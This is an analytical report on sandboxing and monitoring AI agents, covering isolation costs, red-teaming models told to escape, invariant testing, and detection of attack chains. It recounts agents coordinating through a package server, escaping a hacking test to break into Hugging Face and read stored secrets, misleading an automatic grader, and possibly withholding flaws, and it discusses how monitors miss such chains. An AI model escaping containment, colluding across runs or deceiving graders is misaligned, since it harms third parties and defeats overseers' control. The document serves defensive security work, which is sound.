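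OpenAI published its current rules in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI would not need the automatic stop if it were certain that its offline environment had no way out.

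OpenAI first narrowed its agents' connections, and when that failed, it removed live internet access from frontier training altogether. These changes are better evidence that narrowing connections fails than that going offline works, because the offline design has had only a few weeks of use since October.

### What strict isolation costs

The computing overhead of isolation can be modest. Rashidi cites one isolation design, IsolateGPT, that added less than 30% overhead on most of the requests its developers tested. Another, DeltaBox, records only what has changed in an agent's environment, so it can save the environment or restore it to a clean state in under ten milliseconds. But gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls, and some Linux programs don't run on it at all. Rashidi also found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on the same test, so an operator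 can't easily tell how much protection the extra computing provides.

The loss of usefulness is a bigger problem. Trail of Bits notes that people want to see what happens in a VM, move files in and out, and give the agent some network access, and that each of these requires a connection the agent might exploit. OpenAI says its original setup, which included a package server and a web cache, balanced security and utility based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

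Tighter rules also create more work for users. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access and constantly approving its actions. People who face constant requests may well start approving them without reading them. The review suggests staging an agent's changes so that the user can inspect and undo them, which would reduce interruptions without giving the agent unrestricted access.

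Isolation can give agents a reason to look for a way out, as it did in OpenAI's impossible spreadsheet task. An operator who disconnects a sandbox therefore has to check that each task is still possible with what is inside it, or give the agent a way to report that it isn't. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

Strict isolation slows research too. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already linked the pace of the company's work to better safeguards. The two pauses in training happened because OpenAI could not yet trust its sandboxes. An offline environment also makes some experiments less realistic, since an agent can't learn how a live website responds by reading a stored copy.

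The usual compromise is to match isolation to risk. The AI Security Institute's testing tools offer containers for ordinary evaluations and stronger VM isolation for high-risk ones. The NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. In earlier joint guidance reported by Information Security Buzz, it advised companies to start with low-risk uses and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and security tools improve.

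This works only if the operator can tell in advance which runs are risky. A hacking test with the safeguards turned off is an obvious candidate for the strictest isolation. But a capable and persistent model may need a strong sandbox even for a task that looks harmless, such as working on a spreadsheet.

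## How should capable models be used to test a sandbox?

An operator who has removed services, installed updates and restricted credentials still doesn't know whether an agent could chain together the weaknesses that remain. The most direct way to find out is red-teaming, in which the operator tells a capable model to escape and sees whether it can. A poorly designed test can make a sandbox look stronger or weaker than it is, and can also let the model attack other people's systems.

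### A sandbox inside a sandbox

In a safe test, an agent that escapes ends up somewhere harmless. In the tests by Marchand and colleagues, an agent that escaped the container reached the surrounding virtual machine (VM), which held the marker file it had to read.

The file also lets testers verify whether the agent succeeded, because the agent has to submit the exact text. A model's own report of success is much less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 87% of the failed runs that Marchand and colleagues checked, and in one run it submitted 94 wrong answers.

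The outer layer has to hold against any model that gets through the inner one. Marchand and colleagues used a VM with no known vulnerabilities, which was reasonable for the models they tested first. An ordinary VM is no longer enough for the strongest models, since an agent Trail of Bits tested in August 2026 escaped from one using previously unknown flaws. For those models, the outer layer should include a dedicated machine with no connection to other systems.

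The tester also has to show that the test would detect an escape. Marchand and colleagues did this by giving the model a working solution to each task and checking that it could retrieve the file. An operator whose sandbox has no known flaw can plant one in a spare copy. If the model can't find the planted flaw, its failure to escape from the real sandbox is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

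### Testing the whole system

In July, agents got out of OpenAI's environment by going online through the package server. Someone testing a single container would probably have left that server out and missed the route.

OpenAI now warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions in ways that are hard to see when people assess each weakness separately. It plans to look for weaknesses across software components, supporting services and configuration, instead of only testing individual systems.

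A realistic copy of a sandbox therefore needs its own package server, proxies and credentials. The credentials should have the same powers as the real ones but work only inside the copy. The test should also run several agents at once, because the July attack depended on notes that agents left for one another. When OpenAI tested its new training environment in October, its red-team agents found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, which a test with one agent could not have shown.

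*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies, suggests testing what an agent could reach after compromising its workload or a supporting service. A tester can do this by giving the agent control of the copied package server at the start. This reveals weaknesses that an inspector might dismiss because nobody has yet found a way to reach them. It also lets the tester test later layers even if the agent can't get through the earlier ones.

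### Invariants

An invariant is a statement about a system that should always be true, such as "no workload can reach the internet". A red team tries to prove it false, and one counterexample is enough, whatever weaknesses the agent used. The team therefore doesn't have to list the possible chains of weaknesses beforehand.

Software that draws attack graphs also starts from an outcome that must never happen, but it searches only the attacks that an analyst has described. A model can find others, though unlike the software, it can't show that it has tried every possibility.

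The table gives four invariants that a tester could check in a disconnected copy of a sandbox. A server inside the outer layer stands in for the internet.

| Invariant | Where the agent starts | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| No program in the container can read the host's private files | In the container, with administrator rights | The agent submits the text of a marker file on the host |
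| No workload can reach the internet | In the sandbox, with its usual permissions | The agent contacts the stand-in server |
| Control of one supporting service does not open the internet | In control of that service | The agent contacts the stand-in server |
| One run cannot pass information to another | In two runs that should be isolated | The second agent submits a marker that only the first was given |

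The third is close to a requirement that OpenAI announced on August 18. The company said it had designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet.

An invariant can become false without anyone noticing. OpenAI's incident report attributes such gaps to human error, to changes by people who don't realise the changes affect security, and to "several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks". In the made-up sandbox with weaknesses A to E, for example, E was harmless until an update gave the agent ability 3. A red team that repeats its tests after every change can discover that E is no longer harmless, even if nobody has connected E with the update.

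OpenAI is therefore developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. Its existing security and red teams are doing the first assessments, and the company wants later ones to be more autonomous and eventually continuous. It is also adding automated probes that check whether its controls still work.

Red-teaming has not caught everything. OpenAI had hardened and red-teamed its research environments by August 18, but Kahn reports that on September 20, an agent working on an information-search task reached a public chatbot through the service that looks up website addresses. Either the earlier tests missed this gap and needed to cover more, or a later change opened it and more frequent tests would help.

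OpenAI paused training again and said it would confirm the fix and do more red-teaming before resuming. In the results it published in October, the company's own red-team agents were the ones that found the ways out of the sandbox. This was more encouraging about the testing method than the earlier results, but not about the sandbox's security.

### What to vary and record

A test result applies to the model and set-up tested. The tester should try several models, including the strongest available, and record the exact version of each. A newer model may do worse than an older one, as GPT-5.2 did on Marchand and colleagues' tasks.

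The computing budget matters because some escapes take many messages. Most successful runs in the first round of those tasks took fewer than 25 messages, but over a tenth of the successes by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 took more than 100. A tester who stopped every run at 100 messages would have missed them.

A run's token budget can also overstate how much testing took place. Marchand and colleagues later allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, but many agents crashed their own sandboxes. When GPT-5.4 Pro did this, it was typically about 4% of the way through the run. A tester should record how much work the agent did before the crash and shouldn't count such a run as a full attempt.

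The tester should record the number of repeated attempts and whether each agent started from scratch or could use what earlier agents had learned. The two kinds of attempt measure different things, because an agent with notes from earlier runs may need to find only the last weakness in a chain.

Running the test with and without hints shows how much the sandbox depends on its weaknesses staying secret. If a model escapes only when told which weakness to use, the operator should still fix that weakness, because another agent could find it or read about it in a note.

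Refusals can make a sandbox look stronger than it is. About 46% of GPT-5.2's runs contained language that resembled a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation. This behaviour is not evidence that the container would hold against a model that didn't ask. OpenAI turns off some safeguards when it measures hacking ability, and defenders should likewise use versions with reduced refusals if they can get them. These versions are more dangerous to test, so they need a stronger outer layer.

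### Why somebody has to read the transcripts

A marker file shows that an agent escaped the sandbox, but not how. Of the four unintended solutions to Marchand and colleagues' tasks, two bypassed the planted container flaw. One model guessed a default password for the surrounding VM, and another used a default key that the software's maker had published online. In the other two, the designers had installed an old kernel to provide one flaw, but the model found an easier one in the same kernel.

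Without the transcripts, the designers could have credited these models with exploiting the planted flaws, and might have left default logins on the VM meant to contain escaped agents. They turned off password logins, replaced the default keys, and removed an unneeded kernel feature and one of a container's privileges. They also kept checking successful runs for further shortcuts.

An unintended solution is an error for a benchmark designer to correct, but it may be the most valuable result for an operator testing a real sandbox, because it reveals a weakness that the sandbox's designers didn't know about. The AI Security Institute took one such solution as a sign of how easily gaps appear in containers, even those designed by security-conscious teams.

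Testers should also read the transcripts of failed runs, since an agent may have failed because it refused, gave up or crashed the sandbox, not because it met a barrier it couldn't pass. Marchand and colleagues checked all 803 transcripts from the first round with simple programs and had a Claude model classify a selection. It refused to classify some of them, especially those involving exploits it considered harmful. These are among the transcripts a defender most needs to understand, so a person may have to read them.

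### What a failed escape proves

Suppose that every run has the same chance of success, p, and that the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is about 3 divided by n.

| Runs, all without an escape | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
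| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Five failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't escape a sandbox, because a model that succeeds on 45% of attempts would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. Marchand and colleagues, who ran most tasks five times per model, used a different formula and got a similar upper limit of 43% on the success rate.

In July, three attempts to get out of the sandbox through OpenAI's rebuilt package server failed less than two days before another attempt succeeded.

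Large tests can be expensive. Of the two models that took over the Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the second was cheaper, with a median cost of $168 per run. At that price, 300 escape attempts would cost about $50,000 and 30,000 would cost about $5 million. Even a 1% success rate is high for a company that runs many agents, because if 10,000 agents tried to escape, about 100 would succeed. Most agents would not try, but a test in which the model is told to escape can't measure how many would.

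The bound is also too optimistic if the runs aren't independent. If 300 agents all try the same few ideas, the test may be worth little more than a few runs.

However many runs fail, a stronger model or a longer run might still succeed. In the published results for the task built around Dirty COW, an old Linux kernel flaw, 12 models failed in all 56 of their runs. Treating these runs as one sample would put an upper bound of about 5% on the success rate. Claude Mythos Preview then succeeded in three of five runs. It had a larger budget than most of the other models, but three of the models that failed had the same budget.

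A model that fails a task may still be able to exploit the flaw the task tests. Opus 4.5 failed all five of its runs on the Dirty COW task, yet it had used Dirty COW as the first step in one of the unintended solutions.

There are few failures to interpret for stronger sandboxes. *AI Code Sandboxes* (June 2026), a comparison of sandbox software, notes that no benchmark equivalent to Marchand and colleagues' yet covered gVisor or Firecracker. It instead compares properties of the software, including its attack surface, its history of flaws and how quickly its developers release fixes. These properties can't show that a sandbox will contain an agent, but they don't depend on the capability of the model available for testing.

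### When the test causes an incident

In a red-team test, testers tell a capable model to break out of the sandbox, often with some of its safeguards off. Marchand and colleagues ran their tests in a container with internet access and told the model it was "permitted to do anything necessary to complete the challenge". This setup would be reckless with a model that can break into real companies. Testers should name the systems that the model may attack and give it no connection to any others.

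Before each run, an ordinary program should check from inside the sandbox that it can't reach the internet directly or through any supporting service. The testers in Anthropic's four incidents believed their exercises were offline, so it is not enough for the test plan to say that a run is offline.

Experienced testers can have accidents too. In July, a model working on one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks used real accounts and services outside it, according to OpenAI's description of external tests of its models. The model put attack code on a public server, but its set-up did not work. The task hadn't required these actions, and the institute considered them unsanctioned. On July 28, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour.

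OpenAI responded less decisively on June 27, when a security tool detected suspicious activity in its research environment. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym hacking test and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue, and the agents kept their access for another week.

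Staff can easily mistake an escape for normal activity in a hacking test, because the model is supposed to be attacking something. So before the run starts, the tester should decide what will end it, such as any contact with a system that isn't on the approved list. Somebody on duty must also have the authority and means to stop it. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt tests by type of workload, agent or task.

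A successful test may also reveal a zero-day in software that many other organisations use. Under coordinated disclosure, the tester tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to release a fix before publishing details. JFrog, for example, published its advisory on the June flaw in its package server three weeks after OpenAI reported it. Until there is a fix, the tester has to protect the test transcripts, since they may contain a working exploit.

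### Who should test

An operator's staff know the sandbox best and can access all of it, but they may share the mistaken beliefs that made it weak and have reasons to accept a favourable result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that outside evaluators have capable models try to escape from the sandboxes a company actually uses. The evaluators could also examine why some internal agents have fewer restrictions than others, and whether any agents without sandboxes need them.

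OpenAI set some precedent for this kind of access when it let METR's investigators work on its premises after the Hugging Face attack, but they were there to study what the agents had done, not to test the new sandbox. Outsiders also make mistakes. For example, a specialist testing company built the misconfigured exercises that Anthropic, Meta and Google used.

Testing the real sandbox can reveal mistakes that a copy doesn't reproduce, but a successful escape from it is a real incident. A sensible approach is to have capable models attack disconnected copies, and to check the real system's network rules with simple, harmless probes. This would miss a complicated chain of weaknesses that exists only in the real sandbox, so the operator has to keep the copies as close to the real system as possible.

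The model used for testing may be weaker than the model the sandbox has to contain. Most operators and outside evaluators can use only released models, while developers have stronger ones internally. This difference in capability can change the result of a test. On the Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. A developer can test with its newest model, but only by running that model in a sandbox that no equally capable model has tested. The model may also improve during training, so the developer has to repeat the test as training continues.

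Defenders have some advantages that could make up for a weaker model. They can give the model the source code, the configuration, and control of the inner layers, and can restart it as often as they like. The model also doesn't have to complete a chain, since defenders can fix each weakness as soon as the model finds it. But these advantages may not be enough. In Marchand and colleagues' tests, hints about which flaw to look for helped Opus 4.5 much more than GPT-5.

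OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defence against other models. This creates a further risk, because a model trying to escape the sandbox would have a reason not to report flaws it could use. Testers can partly check for this by planting flaws and seeing whether the model reports them, but it could report those and withhold others. Using models from different developers would help if they don't share blind spots or motives.

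If a weaker model escapes a sandbox, the sandbox is unsafe for a stronger one, but it may still be unsafe if the weaker model fails to escape. If no available tester is as capable as the model to be contained, the operator needs protection that works even when testing has missed flaws, such as physically disconnecting the sandbox from other systems.

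## Can monitoring catch a chain while it is being built?

Red-teaming can miss a chain, so an operator also has to watch agents while they work. The operator often has time to step in. The agent in Trail of Bits' last escape from a virtual machine (VM) worked for about 12 hours, and OpenAI's agents were online for more than three days in July 2026 before they ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers. But somebody has to recognise the unfinished chain and stop the run.

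### Ordinary steps in a suspicious order

The early steps of a chain look like ordinary debugging. An agent trying to escape its sandbox may do much the same things as one trying to fix a failed package install, such as reading configuration files, checking which servers respond, retrying with other settings and looking for a login that works.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Each of its steps could look acceptable while the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

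Hacking tests are especially hard to monitor. OpenAI says the filters in its products would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym, the test behind the July attack, as unsafe. But those filters would presumably also have flagged an agent that attacked only the program it was assigned.

A monitor that checks each step separately can flag harmless runs almost as often as chains of weaknesses. Suppose that a chain takes 20 steps and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of flagging each one. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If a harmless run has 200 steps and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of flagging each one, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

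The monitor is ten times as likely to flag a step in a chain as a harmless step, yet it raises an alert on almost the same share of chains as of harmless runs. Counting the flags in each run doesn't distinguish them either, because both average two flags.

### Why most alerts are false

Chains are also much rarer than harmless runs, which makes the problem worse. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector, contrary to what people had previously thought. The share of alerts that are real is:

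p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of runs that contain a chain, d is the chance of an alert on such a run, and f is the chance of an alert on a harmless one.

If 10 runs in 10,000 contain a chain, the monitor in the example raises an alert on about 9 of them and on about 8,650 of the harmless runs. Only about one alert in 1,000 is real, which is about what the operator would find by picking runs at random. Even if a monitor caught all 10 chains and flagged only one harmless run in 1,000, about half its alerts would still be false. In the later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson warns that the false alarm rate a detector needs may in some cases be too low to achieve.

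The argument is weaker where misbehaviour is common. METR estimated that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the July test used the message board, which suggests a rate of a few in a hundred. An alert there deserved more attention than it would among agents doing routine office work.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. Waiting for more evidence is riskier with an AI agent than with a human intruder, because the agent can do more in the meantime.

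### Linking events into one history

Some detection systems try to reduce false alarms by judging connected events together. They use logs to work out which program started another, which files each one wrote, and what later read those files or used the same login. These connected events form one history, even if hours of unrelated work separate them. HOLMES, a research system from 2019, is a well-known example.

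To see how much this could help, suppose the system sorts the 200 steps of each harmless run into ten unrelated histories of 20 steps, and puts all 20 steps of a chain into a single history. The monitor flags steps as often as before, but the operator gets an alert only when one history contains enough flags.

| Flags needed in one history | Chains that cause an alert | Harmless runs that cause an alert | Share of alerts that are real, if 1 run in 1,000 has a chain | Share of alerts that are real, if 1 run in 20 has a chain |
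|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 87% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 61% | 16% | 0.4% | 17% |
| 3 | 32% | 1% | 3% | 63% |

Requiring three flags makes each alert about 30 times as likely to be real when chains are rare, but the monitor then misses two-thirds of the chains. The monitor can do better by also checking what the flagged steps were. Gaining a new permission and then using it is more suspicious than two unrelated oddities.

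The table optimistically assumes that the system links every step correctly. A chain can also extend over several runs, as it did in July. The history of one agent's run would have contained only a small part of that attack, so the system also has to link what different agents do through the services they share.

### Signals

A conventional security tool at OpenAI raised the June 27 alert for a scan of the internal network and the July 19 alert for unusual requests to the system that manages identities and permissions. Since then, OpenAI has been adding sensors on the host machines to detect unusual activity and programs that gain new privileges. It is also setting a common minimum level of monitoring across its research environments.

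Tripwires can reduce false alarms. An operator might plant a fake password or server that no legitimate task needs, so any use of it is suspicious. This largely avoids the base-rate problem, although an agent exploring for harmless reasons could still set off a tripwire. OpenAI's plan includes such tripwires.

Crashes can also be a warning of an escape attempt, although ordinary software crashes too. Many of the models Marchand and colleagues tested damaged their own sandboxes while trying to escape, and the agent Trail of Bits tested froze its host. Programs that manage containers often restart them automatically after a crash, which can erase the evidence. Operators should therefore save the logs before a restart and treat an unexplained kernel crash as a possible failed escape.

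A second model can also review the agent's actions. OpenAI built a monitor for its long-running model that reviews the whole session so far and can pause it for the user to decide whether the model may continue. To test its new safeguards, including this monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

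In one of those misses, the model noticed that a resource was missing and then, without a good reason, logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried to log in to colleagues' machines. The attempts on colleagues' machines failed, so the low rating is fair for that event alone, but the miss is less reassuring because such attempts could also be an early step in a chain.

Monitors can also read the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought). Opening a configuration file, for example, is ambiguous, but the agent may have written down its reason for opening the file. In the ExploitGym runs, some agents tried to mislead the automatic grader about how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI says the agents were "highly explicit" about this in their reasoning, and that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors received.

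Newer models may reveal less. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In a safety overview, OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI plausibly attributes this to better alignment, but if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could come from reasoning that is harder to read.

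OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring, starting with probes of the model's internal activity. A reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and people respond at the end.

Several stages of monitoring can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose that one run in 1,000 contains a chain, and that each stage passes on 90% of chains and 1% of harmless runs. After one stage, about 8% of the remaining runs contain a chain. After two, about 89% do, and the stages together miss only 19% of the chains. But this calculation assumes that the stages' mistakes are independent. If one model flags a harmless debugging session as an attack, the next may well flag it too.

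### What the alerts led to

OpenAI had several signs of trouble before it stopped the tests for good.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages through package servers in June |
| June 27 | OpenAI's security tool detected a network scan | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
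| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after the package server became unavailable | OpenAI took the server offline that day, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security tool detected unusual identity requests | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day |

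In both May and June, staff saw that agents were communicating in ways OpenAI had not intended, so detection did not fail.

The July 5 discovery came nine days after agents gained administrator access to the package server. It depended partly on luck, since nobody noticed the intrusion until the server failed. Even then, OpenAI says, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was.

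Hugging Face detected the attack sooner than OpenAI did, although it had less information because it could see only its own side. It uses a language model to sort through its security data, and correlating several signals revealed the break-in. It cut off the agents about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. OpenAI did not detect the activity on its own side until July 19, six days after the attack had ended.

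One likely reason is that attacks stood out more at Hugging Face. Nobody was supposed to be attacking its production servers, whereas attack commands were routine in OpenAI's test environment. Hugging Face still detected the attack too late to prevent the theft of credentials and private code. The attack took place largely over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

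The attack was hard to follow because the record contained roughly 17,600 actions. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take a person about 49 hours. According to Fortune, Hugging Face warned that AI agents greatly increase the number of routes an attacker can try and the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret.

Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours, a job it says would normally take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack logs. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

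### Would today's monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also tested the automatic reviewer from its coding product, a second model that checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

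OpenAI made both claims after it knew which runs were dangerous. It says that hindsight has helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour, but the next chain may look different. OpenAI also doesn't say how often either system would have flagged a harmless run, and the example with 20 steps and 200 steps shows that a high detection rate means little without that figure.

The claim about paging is still the more informative of the two, because OpenAI reserves pages for its most severe alerts. If the claim is right, the warning would have come early enough to stop the attack. But the responders on June 27 also had an early warning and let the test continue.

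A monitor also has to cover the runs where a chain might appear. In July, OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning concentrated on employees' use of coding agents, not on research tests such as ExploitGym. In the METR report *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on July 21. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this claim.

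OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools, including during training. In August, it said it had paused a type of training on its newest models for two weeks, partly to expand its monitoring.

### Who can stop the run, and how quickly?

The events of July 19 show how much agents can do after an alert. OpenAI's security tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents were reading stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and they eventually read 956 of them. By 15:59, they had broken out of one of the package server's containers, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. At 17:34, an agent solved one of its assigned tasks. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

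OpenAI has since set two 30-minute targets. Its system for monitoring reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. Once paged, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

If OpenAI had met both targets on July 19, it would have paused the agents by 13:03, before any of the three later events. This comparison is generous, because the alert that day came from a different monitoring system and the agents already had some access by then. An hour could also be too long for a simpler attack. In Trail of Bits' first round, the agent took about an hour to write an exploit that froze the host.

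The second target makes staff uncertainty itself a reason to pause. OpenAI is also writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who has the authority to stop a test. These behaviours include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. The responders saw signs of both on June 27.

This policy is practical only if false alarms are rare. If a monitor falsely flags 1% of 10,000 harmless runs, staff have 100 alerts to investigate. At half an hour each, that is 50 hours of work, and every case they can't resolve interrupts legitimate research. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Adjusting it too far could make it miss real chains.

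OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond. Under its November rules, work already stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. That makes sense for an offline environment, where any connection is almost certainly a serious failure. An alert about a suspicious series of ordinary steps is much more likely to be false, so a person usually has to examine it while the agent waits or keeps working.
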